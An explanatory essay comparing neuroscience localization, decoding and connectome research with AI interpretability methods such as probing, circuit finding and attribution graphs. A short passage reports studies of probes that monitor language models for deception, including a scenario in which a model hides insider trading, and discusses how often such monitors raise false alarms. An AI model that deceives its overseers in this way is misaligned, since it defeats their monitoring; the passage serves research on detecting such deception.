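In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned 15 people looking at photographs of faces and common objects. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, responded more to faces than to objects. The researchers then ran new tests, because measuring the patch with the data they had used to find it would have exaggerated the effect. The patch also responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses or hands. They called it the fusiform face area (FFA).

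Isabel Gauthier and colleagues proposed instead that the FFA responds to any category a person is expert at telling apart. Nearly everyone is an expert on faces, which would explain the area's response to them, but it should also respond when birdwatchers see birds and when car enthusiasts see cars. Gauthier's team reported both effects. They also trained volunteers to recognize invented figures called Greebles, and found that training increased the area's response to upright Greebles relative to inverted ones.

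Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, object that Greebles look rather like faces. Three later studies trained people on shapes that did not, and none found a significant increase in the FFA's response. Studies of car and bird experts gave mixed results, and even where expertise increased the response, the FFA responded at least twice as strongly to faces. Kanwisher and Yovel had also asked people to compare houses that differed only in their windows and doors or in the spacing between them. They adjusted the images until this was as hard as comparing faces, and the FFA still responded about three times as strongly to the faces.

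Activity in the fusiform face area (FFA) also predicts success at perceiving faces in particular. Grill-Spector, Knouf and Kanwisher, in *The fusiform face area subserves face perception, not generic within-category identification*, found that it rose when people detected or identified a face. For most other objects, including cars seen by car experts, success correlated with activity in other regions. Gauthier (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account*, still defended expertise as the explanation for the FFA's responses. Expertise may well help explain how the area develops, but the adult FFA responds to faces far more than expertise alone would predict.

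### Overlapping patterns

Kanwisher's team compared average responses, while Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues compared patterns of response across voxels in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001). If three voxels respond to chairs at strengths of 3, 1 and 2, and to shoes at 1, 3 and 2, the average is 2 for both, but the patterns differ.

Haxby and colleagues scanned six people as they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled images. They split each person's data in half and checked, for example, whether the pattern of brain activity for chairs in one half was more like the pattern for chairs in the other half than like the pattern for shoes. These comparisons identified the right category 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they left out every voxel that responded most strongly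 to either of the two categories being compared, accuracy fell only to 94%. Using only the small region that responded most to faces still gave 83%. They concluded that the brain represents faces and objects in widely distributed, overlapping patterns, in which weak responses matter as well as strong ones.

Kanwisher and Yovel replied that a study by Kanwisher's group had found no information in the FFA that distinguished one kind of non-face object from another. They suspected that voxels at the edge of the area include both face cells and neighboring cells. When physiologists put electrodes into a monkey's face patch, 97% of the cells that responded to images were selective for faces. Kanwisher and Yovel also pointed out that some patients who can no longer recognize faces seem to recognize objects normally, so the brain may be able to recognize objects without whatever information the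 FFA contains about them.

The two sets of imaging results may not conflict. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained an artificial network on six categories of images from one of the fMRI studies and analyzed the patterns in one of its layers. Its results were consistent with both Haxby's study and the one from Kanwisher's group. If one system can give both results, neither can establish how the brain is organized.

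### Where the dispute stands

Few people now doubt that the face area exists. *The first comprehensive case study of early-emerging prosopometamorphopsia*, which describes a man who sees faces as distorted, notes that electrically stimulating face-selective areas on the right side of the brain has repeatedly distorted how faces look to patients. But the current can also affect regions far from where it enters the brain. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that, in one patient, stimulating any of four face regions made distant regions, some in the other hemisphere, less selective for faces.

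There is more disagreement about what the area represents. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (Van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs, 2026) analyzed scans of four people who had each looked at 10,000 photographs. It broke down activity in the face, body and scene areas into overlapping patterns that add together, and found between 8 and 20 patterns per area that all four people shared. Most concerned the area's preferred category, but some concerned other things, even in the most selective voxels. Each pattern formed a cluster inside the area and also extended across much of the visual cortex. On this evidence, Kanwisher and Haxby were both partly right.

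Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, accept that the category-selective areas are robust but think these areas have led the field to ask too narrow a question. A jogger who wants to get past a woman with a dog needs to know where the woman is looking, how tight the leash is and whether the grass is wet. These facts come from several categories, and their importance changes if the jogger decides to pet the dog. Experiments that show people isolated faces and empty scenes can't reveal how the brain combines such facts and adjusts their importance to the task.

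Language provides the strongest recent case for localization. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues find each person's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences with activity when they read strings of made-up words. These areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond to both speech and writing, but hardly at all to arithmetic or music. In 2012 Fedorenko's team reported that Broca's area contains patches specialized for language beside patches that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Their positions vary from person to person, so averaging many brains mixes the two kinds of patch.

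The same method works on language models. In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the units in 18 models that responded more to sentences than to made-up words. Removing these units severely damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while removing the same number of randomly chosen units did not.

### Inferring a mental process from an active region

In 2006 Russell Poldrack criticized a common way of interpreting scans, which he called reverse inference. Experimenters see that a task activates a region, recall that earlier studies linked the region to some mental process, and conclude that the task involves that process. If a reasoning task activates Broca's area, for example, they may conclude that people reason in words.

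The earlier studies show how often language activates Broca's area. The experimenters need to know how often activity in Broca's area means language, which also depends on how often other tasks activate it. Poldrack counted both in BrainMap, a database of published imaging results:

| | Broca's area active | Not active |
|---|---|---|
| **Language comparisons** | 166 | 703 |
| **Other comparisons** | 199 | 2,154 |

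The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. Suppose the experimenters thought beforehand that their task was as likely to involve language as not. Bayes' rule then gives

*P*(language | active) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

The scan raised the probability from 50% to 69%, which is weak evidence. If the probability had started at 10%, the scan would have raised it only to 20%.

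These figures depend on which experiments the database includes and on how broadly researchers define Broca's area. Reverse inference works better with a more selective region. If one of Fedorenko's language patches were active in 80% of language tasks and 5% of others, seeing it active would raise the probability of a language task from 50% to 94%. Researchers therefore need to measure how selective a region is. Those who label a direction in a language model "deception" because it is active in deceptive text need to measure the direction's selectivity too.

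### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They analyzed the data using a method common at the time. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significantly more active during the photographs, and some of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain.

This happened because scanner signals are noisy and the researchers had run 8,064 tests. With a threshold of one in a thousand, about eight voxels should pass by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of tests, so a 5% risk requires a threshold of about six in a million for each voxel. A less strict method limits the expected share of false alarms among the voxels that pass. Bennett's team tried both kinds of correction, and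 no active voxels remained.

Statisticians had known this for decades, but the salmon study made it hard to ignore. By Bennett's account, between 25 and 40% of published fMRI studies lacked a proper correction when the team first presented the study. Three years later, fewer than 10% lacked one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists later problems that correcting for the number of tests did not solve, including small samples and standard procedures that still produced too many false alarms. Some researchers had picked the voxels that correlated best with a behavior and then reported the correlation in those same voxels, an error that Kanwisher's team had avoided by running new tests. In a 2020 study, 70 teams tested the same hypotheses on the same scans and often reached different conclusions.

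### What can be decoded and what is used

Haxby's comparison of patterns was an early form of decoding, in which researchers train a classifier to read some variable from brain activity. A successful classifier shows that the activity contains information about the variable, but not that the brain uses that information. A good enough classifier could recognize faces from activity in the retina, since everything a person sees passes through it, but nobody thinks the retina recognizes faces.

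Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) looked for the information in brain activity that matters to behavior. Their classifier drew a boundary between brain patterns for animate things, such as animals, and patterns for inanimate objects. If people rely on the same information, they should categorize pictures quickly when the patterns lie far from the boundary and slowly when they lie close to it. The classifier could decode the category throughout the visual system, but distance from the boundary predicted reaction times in only some areas, most clearly toward the front of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain.

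This is still a correlation, and a region's activity could match people's reaction times without causing them, as activity in the lateral intraparietal area seemed to do in some of the motion experiments. But the correlation does narrow down where an experimenter should intervene.

### Control tasks and removal in language models

The same doubt applies to probing, the counterpart of decoding for artificial networks. In the late 2010s, linguists using probes, mostly simple classifiers, seemed to find nearly every property they looked for, such as whether a word is a noun. The probes also did surprisingly well on networks with random weights.

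One reason is that a probe learns too. It may memorize that "dog" is a noun and then only have to recognize the word "dog" in the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) tested for this with control tasks. They gave each word an arbitrary label, such as 7 for every "dog", and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the network corresponds to these labels, so the probe can only memorize them. A score of 97% on parts of speech is very little evidence about the network if the probe also scores 93% on the arbitrary labels. If it scores only 70% on them, the network itself probably makes parts of speech easy to read.

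A control task can't show whether the network needs the property. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as the verb's tense didn't help. Probes could still read the tense from the trained networks. Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, and training had not removed it.

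To find out whether a network uses a property, one can take it away. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) did this with a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property and then erased the direction *w* that it relied on from the activity *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

Here *w* has length 1, and *h* · *w* measures how far the activity lies along it. With *h* = (3, 1) and *w* = (1, 0), removing that part leaves (0, 1), so a probe that uses only the direction *w* can no longer detect the property. The property may still be detectable along a different direction, so they trained a new probe and repeated the procedure until no linear probe worked. They then measured how much worse the language model BERT had become at predicting missing words, and compared this with the effect of erasing the same number of random directions.

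A probe's accuracy on a property poorly predicted how much BERT depended on that property. Erasing the property has its own weaknesses as a test, since a nonlinear trace may survive and the erased direction may also have carried other information. But it tests whether the model uses the property, which is usually what researchers want to claim and which a probe's accuracy alone can't show.

### Dead salmon in artificial networks

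A network with random weights is an excellent dead salmon, because whatever a method finds there, the network did not learn it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes using such networks as a routine test. Researchers run the whole analysis on the trained network and again on *B* randomized copies. If *k* of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

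With 100 copies, none of which does as well, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of probe. The first used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. It did better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its 100 random copies at any layer. This can happen because a random network still turns each word into its own pattern, so a probe can learn for itself that "awful" signals a negative review. BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, so the result does not show that BERT ignores sentiment.

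Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on random copies of it only in the middle layers. The third experiment repeated part of a well-known study that had found a map of the world in language models. A probe predicted latitude and longitude from a small Pythia model's activity for place names. It accounted for about 45% of the variation using only the word vectors at the model's input. Random layers reduced this to 38%, while trained layers kept it slightly higher than the random ones did. By the last layers, the difference between trained and random was far too large to be chance. So the model does develop its map as it processes a name, but much of the map is already in the input word vectors.

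Even a finding that passes the test can have several explanations. For example, suppose a network's input is 0 or 1, units A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher silences one unit, the network still works perfectly, so the other looks like the whole circuit. To discover that both are connected to the output, the researcher has to give the network a 0 and switch on each unit separately. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this ambiguity as a deeper problem than false alarms, because no amount of extra data from the same experiment removes it.

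### What recent probes can do

Companies now use probes to monitor language models. A probe used this way only has to be right about new cases, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. Probes suit this job because they take very little compute. They reuse activity that the model has already computed, while a second model would have to process the whole conversation again.

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model. They tested the probes in realistic situations, including one where the model hides insider trading. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. They still judged it too weak to be a robust defense.

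Poldrack's calculation is one reason for caution about probes that detect deception. Suppose one response in a thousand is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses but also flags about 1% of honest ones. In 100,000 responses, it would flag 95 deceptive ones and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. The probe is still useful if a slower, more accurate check follows, but an alarm by itself is weak evidence of deception.

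Probes can also fail on new kinds of input. János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that probes trained on short texts to detect misuse for cyberattacks often failed on long ones. They redesigned the probes to handle long inputs, but the probes also needed more varied training examples to work well across other changes, such as conversations with many turns. Combining a probe with a language model that checked the harder cases gave the best accuracy for the cost. Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini.

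## Evidence from complete wiring diagrams

Studies of brain damage, electrode recordings and scans each reveal only part of what a brain contains, so some neuroscientists hoped to map every neuron and connection and then work out behavior from the map, called a connectome. To make one, anatomists cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace each cell from one slice to the next. They look for chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells.

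### The worm's 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimeter long. Its common form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons, and biologists can recognize each one from worm to worm. John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system in 1986. The map had gaps, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that a large one remained in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Even so, for decades no other animal's nervous system was mapped nearly as completely.

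A worm speeds up when touched lightly on the tail and backs away when touched on the head. Before the map was published, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to choose which neurons to kill with a laser, and found the cells that each response requires.

They could not have picked out those cells by following the thickest connections. The neurons that sense touch on the tail make 31 connections with 11 types of cell, but only one of those types is essential for the response, and it accounts for four of the connections. For touch on the head, the essential link is two of 58 connections. The map also didn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Some neurons can contribute to opposite behaviors. One sensory neuron drives the worm away from a pheromone through its chemical synapses, but promotes gathering with other worms through its gap junctions. The map shows both sets of connections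 but can't show which the worm is using.

The Royal Society's *Connectome to behaviour* (2018), a meeting announcement from three decades after the map, called predicting the worm's behavior from its wiring "an enduring challenge". Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than 20 years, objected to the idea that the map had taught nothing. In Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, she said that much of what biologists know about the worm's rapid behaviors came from using it. The touch experiments support her. Chalfie's team used the map to decide where to aim the laser, though they still needed the experiments to learn what effect it would have.

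### Measuring the signals

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons, which the wiring diagram doesn't show. They altered worms so that light could activate every neuron, and so that each neuron would glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron and watched the others. In 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

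Anatomy predicted some of the results. Pairs of neurons with a direct connection were more likely to pass a signal than pairs without one. But many directly connected pairs reliably passed no signal, and some neurons responded strongly to cells that had hardly any route to them in the wiring diagram.

A signal can travel by many routes, so a fair comparison has to include the indirect ones. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, using the number of synapses as the strength of each connection and gene activity to guess its sign. The predicted response sizes had an *R*² below zero, so guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. The agreement remained poor even when they fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements, without adding new connections.

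One reason is that neurons also release substances that drift to cells they don't touch. A neuron called RID has only a few, weak outgoing connections, yet activating it excited three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In mutant worms with defects in this kind of release, those responses shrank or vanished. The researchers found 53 other pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, some in less than a second.

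The experiment was limited because the worms were held still and their genetic changes made them sluggish even when free. The simulation may also have failed partly because its assumptions about timing were wrong. But the evidence from RID doesn't depend on the simulation, and the measured signals predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better than the anatomy did. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* later used a model based on wiring to sort the neurons into groups, which also differed from those other researchers had found in the measured signals.

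### The lobster's stomach

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons, controls the muscles that crabs and lobsters use to grind and filter food in their stomachs. It keeps producing rhythmic activity in a dish, so physiologists could record from its cells one by one and work out the connections.

Selverston (1980), in *Are central pattern generators understandable?*, doubted that the techniques of the time would ever fully explain any but the simplest of these circuits. He worried mainly that physiologists could not find all the neurons. He proposed that they identify every cell, then specify every connection, and then analyze how the synapses behave. Physiologists have come closer to completing these steps for the stomach circuit than for almost any other.

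Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how much such a list would determine. They simulated a simplified circuit for one of the stomach's rhythms, in which three groups of cells fire in turn. They modeled each group as one cell and connected the three cells with seven synapses. They had five versions each of two cells and six of the third, which made 150 combinations (5 × 5 × 6). Four of the synapses could each take five strengths and the other three could each take six, which made 135,000 combinations (5⁴ × 6³). They simulated every pairing of cells and synapses, for a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

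About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. The researchers compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the length of each burst, and 452,516 (2.2% of all the circuits) fell within the lobsters' range on all 15. These included all 150 combinations of cells. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum, and the seventh had to be weak. Two circuits could produce nearly the same rhythm even when their synapses and membrane currents differed at least threefold.

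Conversely, circuits with identical synapses produced completely different rhythms if their cells had different properties. This makes it hard to predict behavior from a wiring diagram, which shows the synapses but not the membrane currents that determine how each cell responds. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study of the same rhythm, found that changes in the synapses disrupt the rhythm less than changes in those currents.

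A simulation can't establish that real lobsters differ this much. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, including Selverston, raised this objection in *Models wagging the dog*, and later measurements have partly answered it. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important properties of the circuit vary two- to sixfold between animals. Crabs cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, and their rhythms stay alike. Under extreme conditions, the rhythms break down in different ways because the underlying circuits were already different.

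The awkward answer to Selverston's question is that a complete account of one lobster's circuit could explain that lobster's rhythm and still be wrong about the next lobster. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* found the same freedom in the settings of another group of model circuits, chosen for their nearly identical timing. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 settings spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

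### The large programs

In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said that scientists could build a human brain in a computer within ten years. The European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as a flagship in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. The next year, just after the project's leaders dropped most research on cognition from the core program, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that called the project too narrow and badly governed. Mediators largely agreed with the critics, and in 2015 the project replaced its small executive committee with a broader board.

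The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It left detailed atlases of the human brain and a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, but not the simulated human brain it had originally promised. That failure didn't test what a complete map can do, because nobody had one. When Markram's separate Blue Brain Project simulated about 31,000 neurons of a young rat's cortex in 2015, it had to fill in most of the connections using rules derived from small samples.

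The BRAIN Initiative, which the United States announced in 2013, mainly promised tools. Parker quotes its aims as producing a "revolutionary new dynamic picture of the brain" and new ways to treat brain disorders. The first aim was easier to pursue step by step than a simulated brain, and the initiative helped to pay for the fly and mouse maps described below. Parker objects to the underlying assumption that a description of cells and their interactions will explain behavior. The number of interactions also grows much faster than the number of cells. By one estimate, describing 1,000 parts that all interact would take 2,000 years, although Parker concedes that no real circuit connects everything to everything.

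In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) use this history to warn interpretability researchers. They cite the judgment that large mapping efforts such as the Human Connectome Project "overpromised and underdelivered". That project is a weak example because it mapped human brains with scanners that can't distinguish single nerve fibers. But their explanation for the disappointing results also applies to finer maps. A part of the brain rarely corresponds to one step of an algorithm, and researchers who claim to start without a theory still have to decide which parts to study and what to count as a function.

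### The fly: wiring plus a task

The best results so far come from the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's whole brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Two models that appeared at about the same time showed how much such maps can predict when combined with a little additional information.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used earlier maps of the part of the fly's brain that processes motion to build a model of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected as they are in the real brain. The maps didn't specify how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or how strong a single synapse is, which left 734 unknown numbers. The researchers set these by training the model to detect motion in film clips, without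 using any recordings from flies.

They trained 50 such models and compared the best ten with the results of 26 published studies. A fly's visual neurons respond mainly to light getting brighter or to light getting darker. Taken together, the models correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which physiologists had measured it. The models also identified T4 and T5 as the cells that first detect the direction of motion.

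The models needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task. With the right wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, they still predicted which cells respond more to light or to dark, but were bad at predicting responses to the direction of motion. Models trained on the task did poorly if they were built only from which types of cell connect, without the connections of individual cells.

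Even both together didn't single out one mechanism. One kind of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 models it also responded to upward motion, in others it responded to downward motion, and in the rest it had no preferred direction. The models with the wrong direction made only 0.4% more error on the task, so performance alone was a poor way to tell which models were right. But these models also had the wrong light and dark preferences in two types of cell that feed into T4. Someone who recorded only from T4 could therefore discard the wrong models and learn something about the other two types.

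Lappalainen and colleagues then asked when their approach should work, using artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. They treated each network as a brain, copied its pattern of connections but not their strengths, and trained the copy on the same task. The activity of matching units in the two networks had a correlation of 0.85 when each network had 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 when each had 80%, apparently because a dense network has many more ways to do the same task. When the copy started from rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 however dense the network was.

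### The fly: wiring plus known inputs

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,000 neurons of the fly brain with one simple rule and no training. Each spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between the two neurons, and a neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse.

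The researchers knew which neurons detect sugar and which motor neuron lifts the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. Activating the sugar neurons in the model made that motor neuron fire. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in only one of 100 simulations.

Next they activated 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model:

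| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicted extension** | 10 | 1 |
| **Model predicted none** | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 types, or 95%. Since few types have any effect, always predicting no extension would have been right for 92, or 87%. Ten of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct, which is better evidence. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding the predictions in this table, 84% did.

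Some of the predictions were surprising. The model correctly predicted that one group of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction, would suppress feeding. In the circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same cell, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings confirmed this. The direct synapse counts are too similar to predict this difference, but in the model the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that hold the cell back.

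The model missed a cell type that seems to promote feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting one that is already silent does nothing. The model also missed a cell type that probably works by releasing the kind of drifting substance that Randi and colleagues found in the worm.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tried to use less information beyond the wiring itself, and predicted that six of the fly's cell types detect the orientation of what it sees. This is closer to the original hope of inferring function from wiring alone, but the prediction also draws on decades of research into how other animals see.

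### Virtual flies and publicity

On March 8, 2026, Michael Andregg, the head of Eon Systems, announced that the company had copied a fly into a computer. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) presented as evidence a simulated brain attached to a simulated body, with "91% behavior accuracy". The announcement credits Shiu's model, and 91% is also the share of Shiu and colleagues' predictions that agreed with experiment. If the number comes from there, it measures how well the model predicted the effects of particular neurons on feeding and grooming, not how well the virtual fly behaves.

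The brain maps Eon used also end at the neck. A nerve cord in a fly's body controls its legs, and *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the simulated brain could move the legs without one. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon had trained additional networks to imitate a walking fly. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

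Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, demonstrated the problem by connecting a model of a worm's brain to a simulated fly's body. They connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of six legs. The fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can't have contained any instructions for walking. The trained network had learned to produce the walking, and the worm's brain only had to supply it with some varied activity.

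Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well. A simple control for every such demonstration is therefore to scramble the connectome and see whether the behavior survives. Shiu's sugar experiment passed a test of this kind. Eon had not published enough detail to tell whether its fly would pass.

The same confusion returned later in the year, after researchers released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord. The map contains about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Within days, programmers had connected it to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the available code and found that most of the demonstrations did not run all the way from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had been trained on a single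 song and made little use of what it saw. The map is still an advance because it lets researchers trace paths from the eyes to the legs through real neurons.

### A cubic millimeter of mouse

In April 2025 the American collaboration MICrONS published a map of about one cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain. That volume contains about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers showed films to the living mouse and recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons, so they could compare what a cell responds to with which cells it connects to.

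In a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even across different visual areas and even among cells whose branches pass equally close to one another. Finding this statistical rule required recordings of the neurons' activity as well as the wiring diagram, and the rule is far from an explanation of how a mouse sees. Nobody has yet predicted a mouse's behavior from its connectome, and many of the connections in that cubic millimeter lead to cells outside it.

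### Networks whose every weight is known

Anyone who downloads an open language model has its complete wiring diagram, including the strength and sign of every connection. Unlike neurons, its units don't also signal through chemicals that drift between them. A computer can calculate the model's activity exactly for any input, which Randi, Lappalainen and Shiu could not do for a nervous system. Yet this has not explained how the models work, so missing data can't be the whole reason why connectomes have explained so little. A list of a billion multiplications predicts the model's activity but is too long for anyone to understand. Researchers need a much shorter description that is still accurate.

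Researchers can search a model for the circuit behind a given behavior. They choose a task and a score, such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", and run the model on a normal prompt and on an altered one with different names. Then they go through the connections, replacing what each one carries in the normal run with what it carried in the altered run. If the score hardly changes, they discard the connection. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

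In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found such a circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect which name appears twice, others stop the model from attending to that name, and the last group copies the remaining name. When everything else was replaced by average activity, the circuit kept 87% of the model's normal preference for the correct name. Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that such percentages can change greatly depending on how the replacement is done, so 87% isn't a fixed property of the circuit. The circuit also covers only one kind of sentence.

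Wang's team at least worked out what the heads do and in what order they act. Vilas and colleagues complain that many interpretability studies stop once they have found a part that affects the output. Krakauer and colleagues made a similar complaint about neuroscience.

### Attribution graphs

The heads in that circuit are large parts that do many other jobs. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a finer method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a substitute model in which each feature takes its input from the original model's activity at one layer and can add to the output of every later layer. Researchers used this method to find the two paths by which Claude adds 36 and 59.

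For a particular prompt, they then fix two things at the values they had in the original model: where each attention head looks, and how much the model rescales its activity. They also add error terms for whatever the substitute gets wrong. The influence of one feature on another is now a simple product:

*influence* = *activation of the first feature* × *strength of the connection*

Suppose two features with activations 2 and 3 connect to a third with strengths 0.5 and −0.2, and an error term contributes 0.1. The input to the third feature is (2 × 0.5) + (3 × −0.2) + 0.1 = 0.5. In an attribution graph, these influences are arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the model's next word. Researchers remove the weakest arrows, group similar features by hand, and test the result by changing the features in the original model.

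A network's weights are like White's map of the worm, while an attribution graph is more like the atlas of measured signals, because it shows which connections mattered on one occasion. But the graph traces connections in a substitute model. Without the error terms, the largest substitute for a small research model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph can't explain why the heads attended where they did, which is sometimes the most interesting step. Each graph covers a single prompt, so supporting a general claim about the model requires many graphs.

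### Several explanations of one network

Prinz and colleagues found that many different circuits can produce the same rhythm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) reported the more troubling result that one network can have many explanations. They trained networks on simple logical tasks, keeping them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Different circuits within a network could each reproduce its behavior perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, using swaps like those of Geiger and colleagues. Several algorithms passed this test, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

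A tiny network shows how this can happen. It has to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Unit A is on if at least one input is 1, and unit B is on only if both are.

| Inputs | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 and 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0 and 1, or 1 and 0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **1 and 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher might conclude that the last unit checks whether A is on and B is off, and another that it checks whether A and B differ. Both descriptions fit every row, because they conflict only when A is off and B is on, and no input produces that state. An experimenter could force that state, but the network never enters it by itself.

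Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for the tiny network, which has only four possible inputs, but riskier for a language model, where people can test only a very small fraction of the possible prompts. Marder's crabs all looked alike until conditions became extreme. Two explanations of a model could likewise give the same predictions for every ordinary prompt and different predictions for a strange one. Researchers who have two such explanations should look for the prompts on which the predictions differ.

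Another option is to build networks that allow fewer explanations. Lappalainen and colleagues found that sparse wiring made a network's activity much easier to predict. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. The circuits they found for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. A smaller circuit allows fewer explanations, though perhaps still more than one. But sparse models need far more computation than dense ones of the same ability, so for now the largest models remain dense.

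## Trying the methods on systems whose workings can be checked

Neuroscientists usually can't look up which of two conflicting explanations of a brain is right, but they can try their methods on a system that people already understand and check the results. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether biologists could fix a radio using the methods they apply to cells. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried something similar with a computer chip.

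### A chip as the experimental animal

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari game console. Another team had already dissolved the casings of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring. Their map contains 3,510 transistors, tiny switches that an electrical signal turns on or off. It is accurate enough that a chip simulated from it can run real games.

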